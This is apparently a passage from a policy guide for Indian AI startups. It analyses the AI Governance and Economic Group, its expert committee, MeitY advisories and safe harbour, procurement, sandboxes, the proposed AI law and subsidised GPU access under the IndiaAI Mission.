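The AIGEG's membership and its ways of influencing outside regulators will partly determine whether startups ever get a common format for model documents or a single form for reporting incidents.

### Who sits on the group

MeitY's *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026), the office memorandum of 13 April, lists ten members:

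- the Minister of Electronics and IT, as chairperson
- the Minister of State for Electronics and IT, as vice-chairperson
- the Principal Scientific Adviser to the government
- the Chief Economic Adviser
- the chief executive of NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank
- the secretary of the Department of Telecommunications
- the secretary of the Department of Economic Affairs, which is part of the finance ministry
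- the secretary of the Department of Science and Technology
- a representative of the National Security Council Secretariat
- the secretary of MeitY, as convener

Three of the ten members come from MeitY. Vaishnaw, who heads MeitY, is also the minister for information and broadcasting, as IAPP notes, so he can settle differences between two of the ministries involved in takedowns without calling a meeting.

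The RBI, SEBI, the telecom regulator, the Competition Commission and the Data Protection Board have no seats on the AIGEG. IAPP reports that their exclusion has raised doubts about how comprehensive the arrangement is. The labour ministry is not a member either. *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026) reports that officials expect the group to concentrate on uses of AI in healthcare, agriculture and education, but the ministries in charge of those fields are not members.

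Regulators have a reason to stay outside the group, since a central bank that took decisions in a body chaired by a minister would look less independent. However, the memorandum does not provide for inviting them to meetings either. Ravindran's committee had proposed a small, permanent group to coordinate policy while sector regulators enforced it. MeitY's group is small, but it has to coordinate regulators who are not members.

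### What MeitY asked it to do

The memorandum gives the group nine tasks:

- coordinate policy across ministries, departments and sector regulators, and oversee issues that cut across sectors
- review existing mechanisms and issue guidelines to hold firms accountable for complying with local laws
- oversee national initiatives on AI governance in the public and private sectors
- promote responsible innovation and beneficial uses of AI in key sectors
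- study emerging risks, gaps in regulation and the need to amend laws
- develop and oversee India's position and strategy on AI governance
- work with industry and others on a ten-year roadmap for deploying AI, including which jobs it will affect, where, and how far it will automate or assist them
- sort uses of AI into classes such as "deploy", "pilot" and "defer"
- assess the effects on the labour market in advance and plan for them, allowing for informal work and for differences in skills and between regions

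None of these tasks mentions startups or the cost of compliance. The closest is promoting innovation, which the group could reasonably take to include reducing paperwork. But the only task that refers to firms' legal duties is about ensuring that firms meet them.

### Where the labour mandate came from

The tasks concerning the roadmap, the three classes and the labour market closely follow *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, a chapter in the 2025–26 Economic Survey, the finance ministry's annual review of the economy. The Chief Economic Adviser, whose office writes the Survey, now sits on the AIGEG.

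The government's economists argued that India has so many workers that it should control how fast companies replace them with AI. Part of their evidence was an analysis of employment in American professional, business and information services from 2016 to 2025, which found that employment had responded less to economic growth since December 2022. They did not attribute the change to AI, and cited other research that found no clear disruption in the American labour market as a whole. The labour mandate therefore rests more on precaution than on measured job losses in India.

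The Survey proposed giving this work to an AI Economic Council, separate from the governance group in MeitY's guidelines. MeitY combined the two, so the same ten people must both promote AI and decide when the country is not ready for it.

The memorandum omits some of the Survey's stronger ideas. The Survey called for every major AI deployment to show a credible path to net social and economic benefit. It also called for regulations requiring companies to register AI products and report on them, so that officials could track how fast AI was spreading. Startups have neither duty today, though the Chief Economic Adviser could raise these ideas again in the group.

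### The expert committee

MeitY signed a second memorandum on the same day to set up the expert committee. MeitY's *Constitution of Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)* (2026) makes the ministry's secretary the chairperson. The other members are Ravindran, IIT Gandhinagar director Rajat Moona, and one representative each from Nasscom, the Data Security Council of India (DSCI) and the Manufacturers' Association for Information Technology (MAIT).

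The committee has six tasks:

- give the group the expertise it needs
- brief it on nationally important questions of AI policy
- advise on new AI capabilities
- identify risks and gaps in regulation
- follow developments in other countries
- advise on India's diplomacy on AI

The committee is purely advisory. Tech Observer's *MeitY Forms Expert Panel to Guide India’s AI Governance Framework* (2026) notes that the AIGEG and the relevant ministries make the final decisions. MeitY's secretary chairs the committee and also convenes the group it advises. This should keep the two bodies coordinated, but it also means that any criticism of MeitY's own rules has to go through the ministry's most senior official.

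Startups have no seat of their own. Nasscom has startups among its members, but it also represents India's largest IT companies. Nasscom also founded DSCI, so two of the three industry seats belong to closely linked organisations. The third, MAIT, represents hardware makers.

Large and small companies often want different things from a regulator. An IT company with thousands of employees could easily pay for a compulsory safety certificate, and might welcome one that kept smaller rivals out of government contracts. A 20-person startup would probably oppose the requirement. A lawyer told Mohanty and Sahu in 2024 that India's technology industry was so fragmented that "there is no one position". One trade body would struggle to represent both views equally well to the committee.

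The committee also has no labour economist, trade union or consumer group, so the AIGEG will have to rely on its own members or outside consultations for advice on jobs. Officials told Aryan they planned consultations to identify which kinds of job are affected.

### The limits of an office memorandum

Digital India's *Government Constitutes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* calls the group India's "central institutional mechanism" for developing and coordinating AI governance policy. The phrase describes the group's place within the government. Because an office memorandum created it, the group cannot fine companies, license products or demand documents.

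The memorandum sets no budget, meeting schedule, deadline or duty to publish decisions. MeitY issued it with the minister's approval, so a later minister could presumably change the group's membership or tasks with another memorandum.

The group can still affect companies through other bodies. MeitY could reissue its guidelines, regulators could adopt its recommendations, ministries could amend their rules, and government departments could add its terms to their contracts.

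### Guidelines that MeitY reissues

The AIGEG can issue guidelines, but companies are not legally required to follow them. The draft IT Rules of March 2026 would let MeitY make some of these guidelines matter much more.

Draft rule 3(4), in MeitY's *Inviting feedback/comments of stakeholders* (2026), would make following the ministry's written advisories and guidelines a condition of safe harbour.

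If the AIGEG wrote a guideline on labelling synthetic voices, MeitY could reissue it as a written order explaining the existing labelling rule. The advert app described earlier would then have to follow it or risk losing its protection from liability for material its users upload. This could happen quickly, because the minister chairs the group and the ministry's secretary convenes it.

The rule covers only documents about "implementation, interpretation or operationalisation" of the duties in Part II of the IT Rules, which deals with intermediaries' due diligence. MeitY could not use it to make a startup report how many jobs its product replaces, because nothing in Part II concerns jobs.

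The rule would also apply only to intermediaries, and many AI companies cannot be sure they qualify as intermediaries. A chatbot firm without safe harbour for its model's answers would have no such protection to lose, though it might still have safe harbour for files its users store.

The ministry's notice calls the amendments "clarificatory and procedural", which understates the change, because advisories create no duties of their own today.

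A court might also object, because section 79 of the IT Act requires intermediaries to observe guidelines that the government may "prescribe", a word the Act defines as prescribing by rules. The government must lay its rules before both houses of Parliament, but it can issue an advisory without telling either house. MeitY could answer that its advisories would only explain duties already in the rules. That argument would be easy to defend for an advisory on the size of a label, but much harder for one that created a new duty.

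IAPP reports that the Editors Guild of India and DIGIPUB, an association of digital news publishers, called for the "unconditional withdrawal" of the draft amendments. MeitY has not withdrawn them, but it does not appear to have notified the advisory rule by 6 December, so the rule remains a draft.

Binding advisories could also protect users. The December advisory on takedown notices asks platforms to tell users what action they have taken and which violation the government alleges, according to Hindustan Times. If the draft rule were in force and covered that advisory, a platform that did not tell users could lose its safe harbour. However, small platforms would have to build a system to send these messages.

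### The advisory of March 2024

The main precedent is MeitY's advisory of 1 March 2024, which briefly required government permission for under-tested AI models. Mohanty and Sahu write that it "jolted the industry". The advisory demanded immediate compliance and also told companies to prevent algorithmic discrimination and the spread of deepfakes.

The ministry had not told startups how to apply for permission, how long a decision would take, or whether a small update to a model needed fresh approval. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the minister of state for IT, said on social media that the permission requirement was meant for large platforms and would not apply to startups, but founders could not be sure that other officials would read the advisory the same way.

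The ministry replaced the advisory on 15 March. According to AZB & Partners, the new version still advises intermediaries and platforms to:

- comply with the IT Act and the IT Rules when using AI
- make sure their systems do not permit bias or discrimination
- label AI output as possibly unreliable, and tell users through a consent mechanism that it comes from AI
- warn users of the consequences of dealing in unlawful information
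- label possible deepfakes or misinformation, or embed metadata in them

Criticism persuaded the ministry to drop its most burdensome demand within two weeks, which is reassuring. But the ministry had also shown that it could disrupt companies' release plans without consulting them or amending a rule.

Under the draft rule, MeitY would have had to state in the first advisory which companies it covered and the legal basis for requiring permission. An exemption for startups could not then have depended on a social media post. A company could also have argued that the demand for permission was inconsistent with the IT Rules, which do not require an intermediary to get approval before releasing a model. But many startups would have delayed the release instead of risking their safe harbour on that argument.

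An official suggested to Mohanty and Sahu that the first advisory was not MeitY's own idea and that another agency had influenced it. If so, a group like the AIGEG might have helped by making that agency defend its proposal to economists and science officials before MeitY published it. But the group could also make such proposals more common, because the National Security Council Secretariat now has a seat and so a regular opportunity to ask for controls on AI products.

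### Regulators and ministries

The AIGEG will rely mostly on persuasion to influence financial regulators. One useful link is the secretary of the Department of Economic Affairs, who usually holds a government seat on the RBI's central board. The government can also give SEBI binding directions on questions of policy, and it can direct the RBI in the public interest after consulting its governor, but the government is very unlikely to use these powers over the format of a vendor's documents.

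To get a common format for model documents, the group would probably have to ask the RBI, SEBI and the insurance regulator to agree on a draft and then publish it themselves. Each would want the format to include everything it needs for its own inspections. The RBI might be reluctant to reopen the model-risk guidance it issued only on 3 December.

Health startups have an even longer route because the health ministry, which makes the rules on medical devices and oversees the drug regulator, has no representative in the group. If the AIGEG decided that a diagnostic tool should not need fresh approval after every retraining, someone would have to take the idea to the ministry.

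MeitY can act much faster on its own rules. It took less than four months to turn its draft on labelling into binding rules, and it could ease the takedown deadlines or the data retention period by the same procedure. The AIGEG's study of regulatory gaps could provide reasons for such changes, but the ministry does not need the group's permission to amend its rules.

It could also use its rules to increase burdens, but some of the changes under discussion would need more than rules. Business Standard's *Govt weighs removing 'blanket protection' for social media platforms* (2026) reported that the government was considering narrower safe harbour for social media platforms in November, and officials had told Aryan in April that the AIGEG would push for a single legal framework for AI companies. Changing section 79 or passing a new AI law would require a vote in Parliament.

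### Public procurement

Government departments can require things of suppliers that no law requires. If the AIGEG recommended a safety test and departments included it in their tenders, a startup that skipped the test would lose the chance to sell to them.

The Economic Survey recommends this approach, calling access the state's "most effective lever". It suggests that companies should qualify for government datasets, national AI programmes, regulatory sandboxes and public contracts only if they meet duties on accountability and on keeping the value of Indian data in India. The government could then influence companies' behaviour without passing a law. These conditions would in practice be mandatory for a startup whose main customers are state hospitals or schools.

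In July MeitY's National e-Governance Division chose six companies to carry out AI projects for central departments, state governments and public sector companies, as ANI reported in *MeitY Empowers 6 Firms for Government AI Mission* (2026). They are Tata Consultancy Services, CoRover, NEC, Innefu, Kyndryl and Cactus. Their place on the list lets public bodies engage them directly, which shortens procurement. The arrangement lasts two years, with an optional third.

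The list includes some very large firms and smaller ones such as CoRover, which makes chatbots. A startup that is not on it can still bid for other tenders or work as a subcontractor, but a department in a hurry has good reason to call one of the six listed firms first. ANI's report does not link the AIGEG to the selection, but if MeitY wanted to give firms a commercial reason to follow the group's guidelines, it could include them in the terms of the next list.

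### Deploy, pilot, defer

The memorandum gives four criteria for sorting uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer": the availability of data, skills, legal frameworks and the "capacity for labour adjustment". The last presumably means how easily affected workers could move to other jobs.

These classes differ from those in the European Union's AI Act, which depend mainly on how much harm a system could do. The AIGEG's criteria do not mention safety, though the group could treat it as part of the legal framework. If it does not, the group could defer a safe product because too many people would lose their jobs, and approve a riskier one in a field with good data and trained staff.

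The loan assistant would be a difficult case. Lenders have plenty of recorded calls, Indian engineers know how to build voice software, and the RBI has rules on digital lending. But a good assistant could replace many call-centre workers, some of them in towns with few other office jobs. The startup could meet every legal requirement and still have its product classed as "pilot" or "defer" because of job losses it cannot prevent.

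Much would depend on how broadly the group defines a use. "Customer service by voice" would include the loan assistant and thousands of other products. "Explaining loan terms to borrowers, with a human available" would be narrower, and the group might class it as ready. The memorandum does not specify who may propose a use, whether companies will have a hearing or how often the group will review its decisions. Frequent reviews would matter because an AI product can improve a great deal in six months.

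MeitY has not explained what legal effect the classes will have. The table distinguishes effects that publishing a classification could have on its own from those that would need further legal action.

| Class | Possible effect of publication alone | What would need an Act, a rule or a regulator's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy | Departments and cautious companies buy sooner | Relief from existing duties or protection from liability |
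| Pilot | Buyers start with a small trial | A compulsory trial before general sale |
| Defer | Departments stop buying, and private customers and investors hesitate | A ban on sales or an order to withdraw a product |

A "defer" label could not by itself force a product off the market. The Constitution protects the right to carry on a business, and the government can restrict that right only through law, so an office memorandum would not be enough. The loan assistant's contracts would remain valid, and its founders could keep signing new ones.

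The label could still do a lot of damage. A public-sector bank might not renew its contract, because its managers would have to explain why they were using a product a minister's committee had advised against. A private bank's risk committee could restrict the assistant to minor tasks. Investors might delay a funding round until they knew whether a ban would follow. Unlike a large company, a startup with six months' cash might not survive until the next review.

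If a regulator turned the label into a binding direction, it would have to decide what happens to existing customers. It could let them finish their contracts or set a date for them to stop using the product. The Economic Survey suggests that a council "may be empowered" to classify uses of AI, but doesn't specify what powers it should have. The memorandum gives the AIGEG this task but no powers to carry it out. The group could remove much of the uncertainty by stating at the outset that its classes are advice to government departments and do not restrict private sales.

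### Regulatory sandboxes

A "pilot" label would fit a regulatory sandbox. In a typical sandbox, a company applies with a product that existing rules make difficult to test. The regulator decides which rules to relax, how many customers may take part and how long the trial will run. It then evaluates the results and decides whether the company may proceed under the ordinary rules.

India's financial regulators have several years' experience with sandboxes. The RBI set up its sandbox in 2019, and in 2021 six firms completed its first round of tests, which covered retail payments. The RBI found their products acceptable within the limits of the tests, and banks could then consider adopting any that met all the usual requirements. A successful trial therefore gave a startup evidence to show customers, but not a licence or guaranteed sales.

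SEBI opened its regulatory sandbox in 2020 to the firms it registers, so an unregistered startup needs a registered partner. Published results from this sandbox are harder to find. In 2022 the financial regulators agreed on a joint procedure for products that fall under more than one of them. The Pune startup, which sells one credit model to a bank and an insurer, might be able to use it. The procedure also shows that these regulators can coordinate without the AIGEG.

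A sandbox can relax only the rules that its operator controls. The RBI could let a bank try the Pune model on a few hundred shopkeepers before completing every internal approval, but it could not waive the DPDP Act's consent requirements. The RBI's sandbox also keeps the RBI's own requirements on customer privacy, security and identity checks. The English-tutoring startup's main difficulty is the ban on monitoring children, which only the government could lift for a trial, using its exemption powers under the DPDP Act.

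The AIGEG could help here by arranging a single trial in which MeitY handled the data protection questions and a sector regulator handled the rest. Officials told Aryan that the group's proposed framework would include sandboxes, but Aryan describes these as limits that AI products "must not overstep", which sounds more like a set of restrictions than a trial under relaxed rules. If the government also follows the Economic Survey and admits only companies that already meet its accountability conditions, the smallest startups may have trouble getting in.

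### The record since April

Neither the AIGEG nor the TPEC appears to have announced a meeting or published any recommendation, guideline or classification by 6 December 2026. When MeitY announced the TPEC in April, News On AIR's *Govt constitutes technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG* (2026) reported that the committee would help the AIGEG make well-informed decisions on policy design and regulation. Tech Observer noted that nobody had yet announced its first meetings or priorities.

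Neither of the two bodies has given founders anything to plan around for almost eight months. They may have met in private, since nothing obliges them to publish minutes, and ministries often work on a proposal for months before releasing it. In the same period, the RBI drafted and issued its model-risk guidance, and Vaishnaw said on 8 October that a consultation paper on an AI law would appear within a month, according to Hindustan Times. The guidance was publicly presented as the RBI's work and the planned paper as MeitY's.

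### Fewer forms or one more layer?

The case for the AIGEG is that disagreements inside the government hurt companies. Mohanty and Sahu found that officials held several different views on AI in 2024, and they attribute the government's changes of direction to these differences. By meeting regularly, the group could settle some disagreements before they affected companies. Without new powers, it could publish the list of applicable laws that Ravindran's committee recommended, get MeitY and CERT-In to accept the same incident form, and stop two ministries from drafting overlapping guidance.

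The group could instead add its own requests without removing anyone else's. It can issue guidelines but cannot cancel the RBI's, so a bank might ask its vendors to follow both. Lawyers and procurement officers tend to add new official documents to their checklists, even voluntary ones. Because of the group's labour tasks, companies may also have to estimate how many jobs a product affects, which no financial or medical regulator now asks startups to do.

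The memorandum is consistent with either outcome, but the group's membership makes the second somewhat more likely in finance and health, because removing a requirement there needs the consent of a regulator or ministry outside the group, while adding a guideline needs only the agreement of its members. The first is more realistic for data protection and online content, where MeitY writes the rules and could replace several documents with one.

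The Economic Survey's recommendations would give small companies some protection. It recommends lighter duties for startups than for large companies under its proposed data framework, and oversight of AI by existing sector regulators. It also recommends building coordination first and introducing binding measures last. If the AIGEG followed that order, it would begin with the master list and the shared forms, which would also show, with little effort, whether regulators are willing to cooperate with it.

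## The proposed AI law and what it could require

Parliament could settle questions that the AIGEG can only study, such as who is liable when a chatbot defames someone. As of 6 December 2026, the government had published neither a bill nor the consultation paper it had promised. Information about the planned law comes from speeches, interviews and unnamed officials.

### How the government changed its mind

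The government had kept open the possibility of an AI law even while arguing against one. The Week's *India's AI safety push* (2025) reported that in September 2025, as the government prepared the AI Governance Guidelines, it expected that the parts needed for citizens' safety could become law over time. A month later, Vaishnaw told the NDTV World Summit that AI "cannot be regulated simply by passing a law", according to NDTV's *India will have deepfake regulations very soon* (2025). In December, the ministry told Parliament that India did not need a general AI law at that stage.

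In March 2026, Parliament's Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology recommended that the government explore a comprehensive law to prevent the misuse of AI, according to the law firm Khaitan & Co (2026). In late April, about two weeks after MeitY created the AIGEG, unnamed senior officials told Aryan that the group would push for one legal framework covering every company that offers AI tools in India, including developers of small language models.

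On 11 June, Vaishnaw told the news agency Press Trust of India that the country needed a new law because AI had changed so much since Parliament passed the IT Act in 2000. Azdhan (2026), in *Ashwini Vaishnaw calls for a new AI Law*, pointed out that this reversed both the ministry's position and the minister's own reply to Parliament in 2023.

On 3 July, MeitY's secretary, S. Krishnan, said the time had probably come "to look at a separate legislation", according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026). Seven months earlier he had defended relying on existing laws. On 9 July he said the ministry would consult stakeholders and begin drafting, though IAPP notes that the form and scope of the law remained open.

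On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month. On 23 October, back at the NDTV World Summit, he said AI's risks now warranted a law and additional regulation. EconoTimes notes that he did not explain why he changed his mind. Security worries probably contributed. In June the RBI gave banks until the end of the month to assess their exposure to cyberattacks that use the most advanced AI models, according to IAPP. Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) reported that by September, incidents involving AI agents had revived the debate over binding oversight and independent testing.

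The paper had not appeared by 6 December, when Hindustan Times reported that MeitY attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models. Those developments could plausibly justify revising parts of it, but models will keep improving while officials write, so MeitY could keep delaying the paper for the same reason.

### What the law may contain

Vaishnaw has described the consultation paper only in broad terms. He said on 8 October that it would focus on safety, deepfakes and skills, and on making sure AI leaves nobody behind. He also wanted industry to take the main responsibility for dealing with the risks, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). Free Press Journal's *Govt Plans To Release Consultation Paper On AI Regulation Within A Month* (2026) adds psychological risks to the list. Vaishnaw said the paper "will form the basis for the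 regulations on AI", as quoted by Aryan (2026) in *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*.

The more detailed accounts date from July and rely on unnamed officials. The Indian Express reported that MeitY was considering a law separate from the IT Act, according to a summary in Ease My Prep's *Centre weighs curbs on AI autonomy, consent rules for deepfakes* (2026). The law would require consent for synthetic media and limit what AI agents may do on their own. Business Standard reported that it could also cover the liability of companies that develop advanced models and the ownership of data that AI systems process, according to Outlook Business' *What is safe harbour and why is India rethinking it*. The law might also set a broad risk framework for companies launching new AI services in India, according to Ojha's Hindi report, *AI पर सख्त नियमों की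 तैयारी!* (2026). MeitY also planned to consult the RBI and SEBI about sandboxes.

These accounts overlap with Vaishnaw's October remarks on deepfakes and companies' responsibility for harm, but the reported remarks did not mention safe harbour, data ownership or limits on agents. *India's Emerging AI Law*, from Anantam IAS, notes that the government released no draft bill in July, so founders can treat those ideas as options officials were studying.

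The law's effect would depend on a company's place in the supply chain. Suppose an Indian lab trains a speech model from scratch, a Bengaluru firm fine-tunes it on regional accents, and the English-tutoring startup pays per minute of speech to use the result through an interface. The table lists inferences about what each element of the law could require of each of them.

| Reported element | Lab that trains the model | Firm that fine-tunes it | Startup that uses the interface |
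|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for output | Prove that it trained and tested the model with care | Show which faults its own changes could have caused | Keep logs of instructions and answers, and negotiate compensation terms with suppliers |
| Consent for synthetic media | Build in ways to refuse imitations of real people | Get permission from the people whose voices it records | Collect and store permission before copying anyone's voice |
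| Data consent and ownership | Record where its training data came from, and perhaps license or remove some | Do the same for its accent recordings | Tell learners whether a supplier will train on their speech |
| Limits on AI agents | Provide controls that stop the model or restrict its actions | Check that the controls still work after fine-tuning | Decide which actions need a person's approval |
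| Risk framework for new services | Publish test results and known weaknesses | Test the changed version | Assess the risks of the tutor before launch |

#### Liability

Liability is probably the part of the proposed law with the most money at stake. Current law is unsettled on whether safe harbour covers content that a company's own model writes, so the company should already assume it doesn't. The Indian Express reported that officials find AI models harder to deal with than social media because models "editorialise" what they learned from the internet and their answers are hard to trace to a source. The government has asked two private-sector legal experts to draft separate liability frameworks, which suggests it had not settled on an approach by July.

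Manish Mohta, founder of Learningspiral.ai, told Outlook Business that liability should be "proportionate and shared among all involved parties". Who pays depends on the details. Suppose the tutor teaches a learner that an insult is a polite greeting, and she loses a job because she uses it. The cause might be the lab's training data, the Bengaluru firm's recordings or the startup's instructions to the model.

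If the law let the learner claim the full amount from any of the three companies, she would probably sue the tutoring startup, because she has a contract with it. The startup would then have to recover the money from suppliers whose training data it cannot inspect. If each company were liable only for its own share, the startup would be safer, but the learner would have to work out which company was at fault. A law could ease this problem by requiring suppliers to hand over test records after a complaint, which would place some burden on the lab and the Bengaluru firm but very little on the startup.

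#### Consent, data and agents

A consent rule would go further than the current labelling rules. The advert app can currently generate a labelled video of a shopkeeper's employee, as long as the video isn't deceptive or otherwise unlawful. Under the reported proposal, someone would have to get her permission and keep proof of it. The law would need exceptions for satire and news, since politicians could otherwise block parodies of themselves by refusing consent.

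The data proposals would affect the lab most. According to Vision IAS's *Centre weighs curbs on AI autonomy, consent rules for deepfakes* (2026), the DPDP Act's exclusion for data that people have made public themselves is a problem because it leaves photographs on social media largely unprotected from scraping. If Parliament narrowed the exclusion, a lab that trains on public pages would have to filter out more material or pay for it. The tutoring startup would notice only if its supplier raised prices.

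The government is considering how independently AI agents may act and whether they may keep data after finishing a task. A ban on keeping data could badly damage the coding tool described earlier if it relies on keeping a customer's software between jobs. The tool would have to reread the software for each job, and the customer would pay for the extra computing. Officials were examining Singapore's framework for agents as a possible model, according to Vision IAS. That framework is voluntary, so it gives little idea of how strict an Indian law would be.

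#### The risk framework

A risk framework for new services could affect more startups than any other part of the proposed law, because nearly every AI startup launches one. The burden would depend on whether companies could assess their own products or needed official approval. Founders could complete a short self-assessment in a few days. An approval requirement would bring back the uncertainty that MeitY's short-lived permission requirement caused in March 2024.

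### Who is writing it

Neither the AIGEG nor the TPEC appears to have a formal role in drafting the law. The Indian Express reported that MeitY's cyber-laws division was looking for gaps in the IT Act and its rules. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* had recommended a similar review, followed by targeted amendments where existing laws fell short. The division's work overlaps with the AIGEG's task of studying regulatory gaps.

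Krishnan also described drafting as the ministry's job. He told reporters in July that officials could prepare a bill, but that he could not comment on when it would come out. Vaishnaw said in October that he would ask "the department" to produce the consultation paper. IAPP describes the AIGEG as a coordinating body that already existed when the legislative work began, and mentions no drafting role for it.

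The same people run both efforts, though. Vaishnaw chairs the AIGEG, while Krishnan convenes it and chairs the TPEC. They could show a draft to either body without announcing it, and the economic affairs and telecoms secretaries could raise objections there before the bill reached the Cabinet. Nasscom, DSCI and MAIT would see it early through their seats on the expert committee. A startup outside those groups will probably have to wait for the public consultation.

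The officials who spoke to Aryan in April were right that the government would move towards a single framework, but the AIGEG may not have persuaded it to. The parliamentary committee had already asked for a comprehensive law, and Vaishnaw could change his own ministry's policy without the group's advice.

### The arguments for and against

Nobody outside the government has a text to comment on, so most of the published arguments are general.

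One reason for a new Act is that companies could challenge the labelling rules in court, according to legal experts cited in Financial Express' *New AI law to be modelled on IT Act* in November 2025. The rules draw their force from the IT Act, which does not specifically deal with AI. If a court struck them down, startups that had built labelling systems would have wasted their money. Parliament could remove that risk with a few sections, and could also limit what MeitY may demand through advisories.

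Clearer liability rules would help startups that sell to cautious customers. IMA India's *Rules of an unruly game* finds that India has no settled cross-sector standards for liability for AI output or for the lawful use of personal data in training. It also finds that large regulated companies are governing themselves ahead of the law, so a startup may have to satisfy each customer's policy. A law that specified what a hospital or lender would be liable for might do more for a startup's sales than another voluntary certificate.

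Supporters also argue that voluntary rules reach the wrong companies. Outlook India's *India's AI Legal Crisis* points out that security, audits and transparency cost money, so the firms that adopt them voluntarily tend to be those already inclined to behave well. A careful startup can therefore lose customers to a cheaper, careless rival. BasisPoint Insight's *India's AI Reckoning* calls the government's move away from light regulation well timed and says regulators should approve AI-led automation in healthcare and finance before anyone deploys it. Such a requirement would be hard on the Pune credit startup, whose customers already have to validate its model.

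Victims of deepfakes could benefit too. In August the Bombay High Court ordered social media platforms to remove fakes about the minister Nitin Gadkari and his family. IAPP reports that the court also asked why platforms had no effective way to deal with clearly abusive material unless the victim went to court. Unlike a Union minister, most people can't afford lawyers. Still, the two-hour limit on impersonation complaints already covers much of this problem on paper, so better enforcement might help as much as a new law.

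The obvious objection is the cost to small firms. Outlook Business expects companies to spend more on monitoring, risk assessment and documentation, and much of that cost would not shrink with the size of the company. Shrish Anand Lal, an executive director of MiFiX.ai, told the magazine that companies that design for auditability and human accountability from the start will be better prepared. That is good advice for a startup writing its first version, but less useful to one that has a finished product and six months of cash left.

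A law could also lock in the wrong requirements. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024 and has already had to change it. Khaitan & Co's *Global AI Brief* (2026) reports that amendments in July 2026 simplified the Act and delayed its rules for high-risk systems until December 2027. Those rules had been due in August 2026, so companies that prepared on time spent the money more than a year early. The EU did not delay its rules on labelling deepfakes, a narrower subject on which India already has binding duties. Krishnan acknowledged the difficulty in July, when he said "The law has to keep pace with technology", according to IANS's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026).

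Parliament could reduce this risk by putting stable principles in the Act, such as who is liable for what, and leaving technical requirements to rules that MeitY can amend. But the more Parliament leaves to rules, the less certainty the Act gives founders and the more power it gives the ministry.

Duplication is a more serious obstacle to a single rulebook. Anantam IAS points out that a new statute would have to fit around the existing rules on synthetic media. None of the July reports suggests that the RBI, SEBI or the drug regulator would lose any powers. Unless the law repealed or overrode some of their requirements, the Pune startup would have to comply with both the new law and everything its bank already demands. A law therefore looks more likely to clarify liability than to reduce the number of rulebooks.

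### Sparing small firms

The reported contents of the proposed law include no size threshold or exemption for startups. According to IANS, policymakers are trying to address the risks of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, while leaving startups enough flexibility. In his quoted remarks, Krishnan refers more vaguely to safeguards that do not "stifle innovation".

Indian law already offers patterns to copy. The IT Rules place additional duties on large social media platforms, as CMS explains, and the DPDP Act lets the government exempt startups from some duties. For an AI law, Parliament could draw the line in several ways:

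- **Turnover.** This is easy to check, and the official definition of a recognised startup already includes a turnover limit. But a three-person company can run an app that makes fake nude pictures, and its turnover is no guide to the harm it causes.
- **Number of users.** A user limit suits platforms. It is harder to apply to a startup with one customer, if that customer is a bank with ten million borrowers.
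- **Computing power used in training.** The EU uses this measure to help identify the most capable general-purpose models. It would spare nearly every startup that fine-tunes a model or uses an interface, but it would miss dangerous uses of small models.
- **The use itself.** Duties could apply to lending or diagnosis and not to writing adverts. This follows the harm most closely, but it would catch many small firms in health and finance.

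A combination would probably work best. Every company could have a few basic duties, such as blocking sexual images of children, while audits and detailed documentation would apply only to high-risk uses or very capable models. The government should also bring any exemption into force before the duties, rather than on the same day, as under the DPDP Act.

Even a generous exemption would do little for startups that sell to banks, because the banks' contracts would probably impose the same requirements. Small firms that sell directly to consumers would gain the most.

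### How long it could take

India's data protection law is the obvious comparison, since MeitY wrote that too.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 2018 | An expert committee under the retired judge B. N. Srikrishna submits a draft bill |
| December 2019 | The government introduces its own version, and Parliament sends it to a joint committee |
| December 2021 | The committee reports and proposes many changes |
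| August 2022 | The government withdraws the bill |
| November 2022 | MeitY publishes a new, shorter draft |
| August 2023 | Parliament passes the Act |
| January 2025 | MeitY publishes draft rules |
| November 2025 | MeitY notifies the final rules |
| May 2027 | Companies' main duties begin |

The whole process will have taken almost nine years. At that pace, a consultation paper published in January 2027 would lead to binding duties in late 2035. But the first four years produced only a bill that the government abandoned. MeitY's new draft became an Act in just nine months. Companies then waited more than two years for the rules and got up to 18 months to prepare.

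An AI law could move faster. The minister and his most senior official have both publicly committed to regulation, and a parliamentary committee has asked for it. MeitY also has recent practice from its quick work on the labelling rules. Parliament can act quickly when the government wants it to. In August 2025 it passed a ban on online money games within two days of the bill's introduction. A short law on deepfakes or liability could pass as quickly, which would leave startups almost no time to comment.

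A broad law would take longer. The proposed Digital India Act, which would replace the IT Act, has been in draft since 2023, according to Chambers. IAPP suggests that the government might fold its AI provisions into that act, which could delay them too. India must also hold a general election by mid-2029, and a bill still pending in the Lok Sabha when the house dissolves will lapse.

If MeitY publishes a draft bill in the second half of 2027 and it moves about as fast as the second data protection draft did, Parliament could pass it in 2028. Most duties would then take effect in 2029 or later, after rules and a transition period. This is a rough estimate based on one precedent, and a serious incident could shorten the timeline considerably.

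Ministers' target dates have been optimistic. According to Outlook Business, Vaishnaw said on 18 September 2025 that the government would notify the data protection rules by the end of the month and that he hoped to launch the AI governance framework by 28 September. The framework came out on 5 November and the rules on 13 November. By 6 December 2026, the consultation paper was already about a month late, so founders budgeting for 2027 should prioritise the May data protection deadline over any AI law.

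## Computing power, training data and public money

Besides complying with the rules described so far, an AI startup needs computing power, training data and enough money to last until customers pay. The government's main programme for supplying these is the IndiaAI Mission, which the Cabinet approved in March 2024 with ₹10,372 crore (about 104 billion rupees) to spend over five years. MeitY runs the mission, so the AIGEG's chair and convener can already change how it works without the group.

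### What the subsidised processors cost

Developers train and run AI models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. Under the mission, data-centre companies bid to supply GPUs by the hour, and the government pays part of the bill for users it approves. By March 2026 the mission had "onboarded" 38,231 GPUs at a subsidised price of around ₹65 an hour, according to IANS's *IndiaAI Mission Onboards 38,231 GPUs, Approves 190 Projects to Boost Ecosystem* (2026). The government's February summary of the *India AI Governance Guidelines* gives a target of 100,000.

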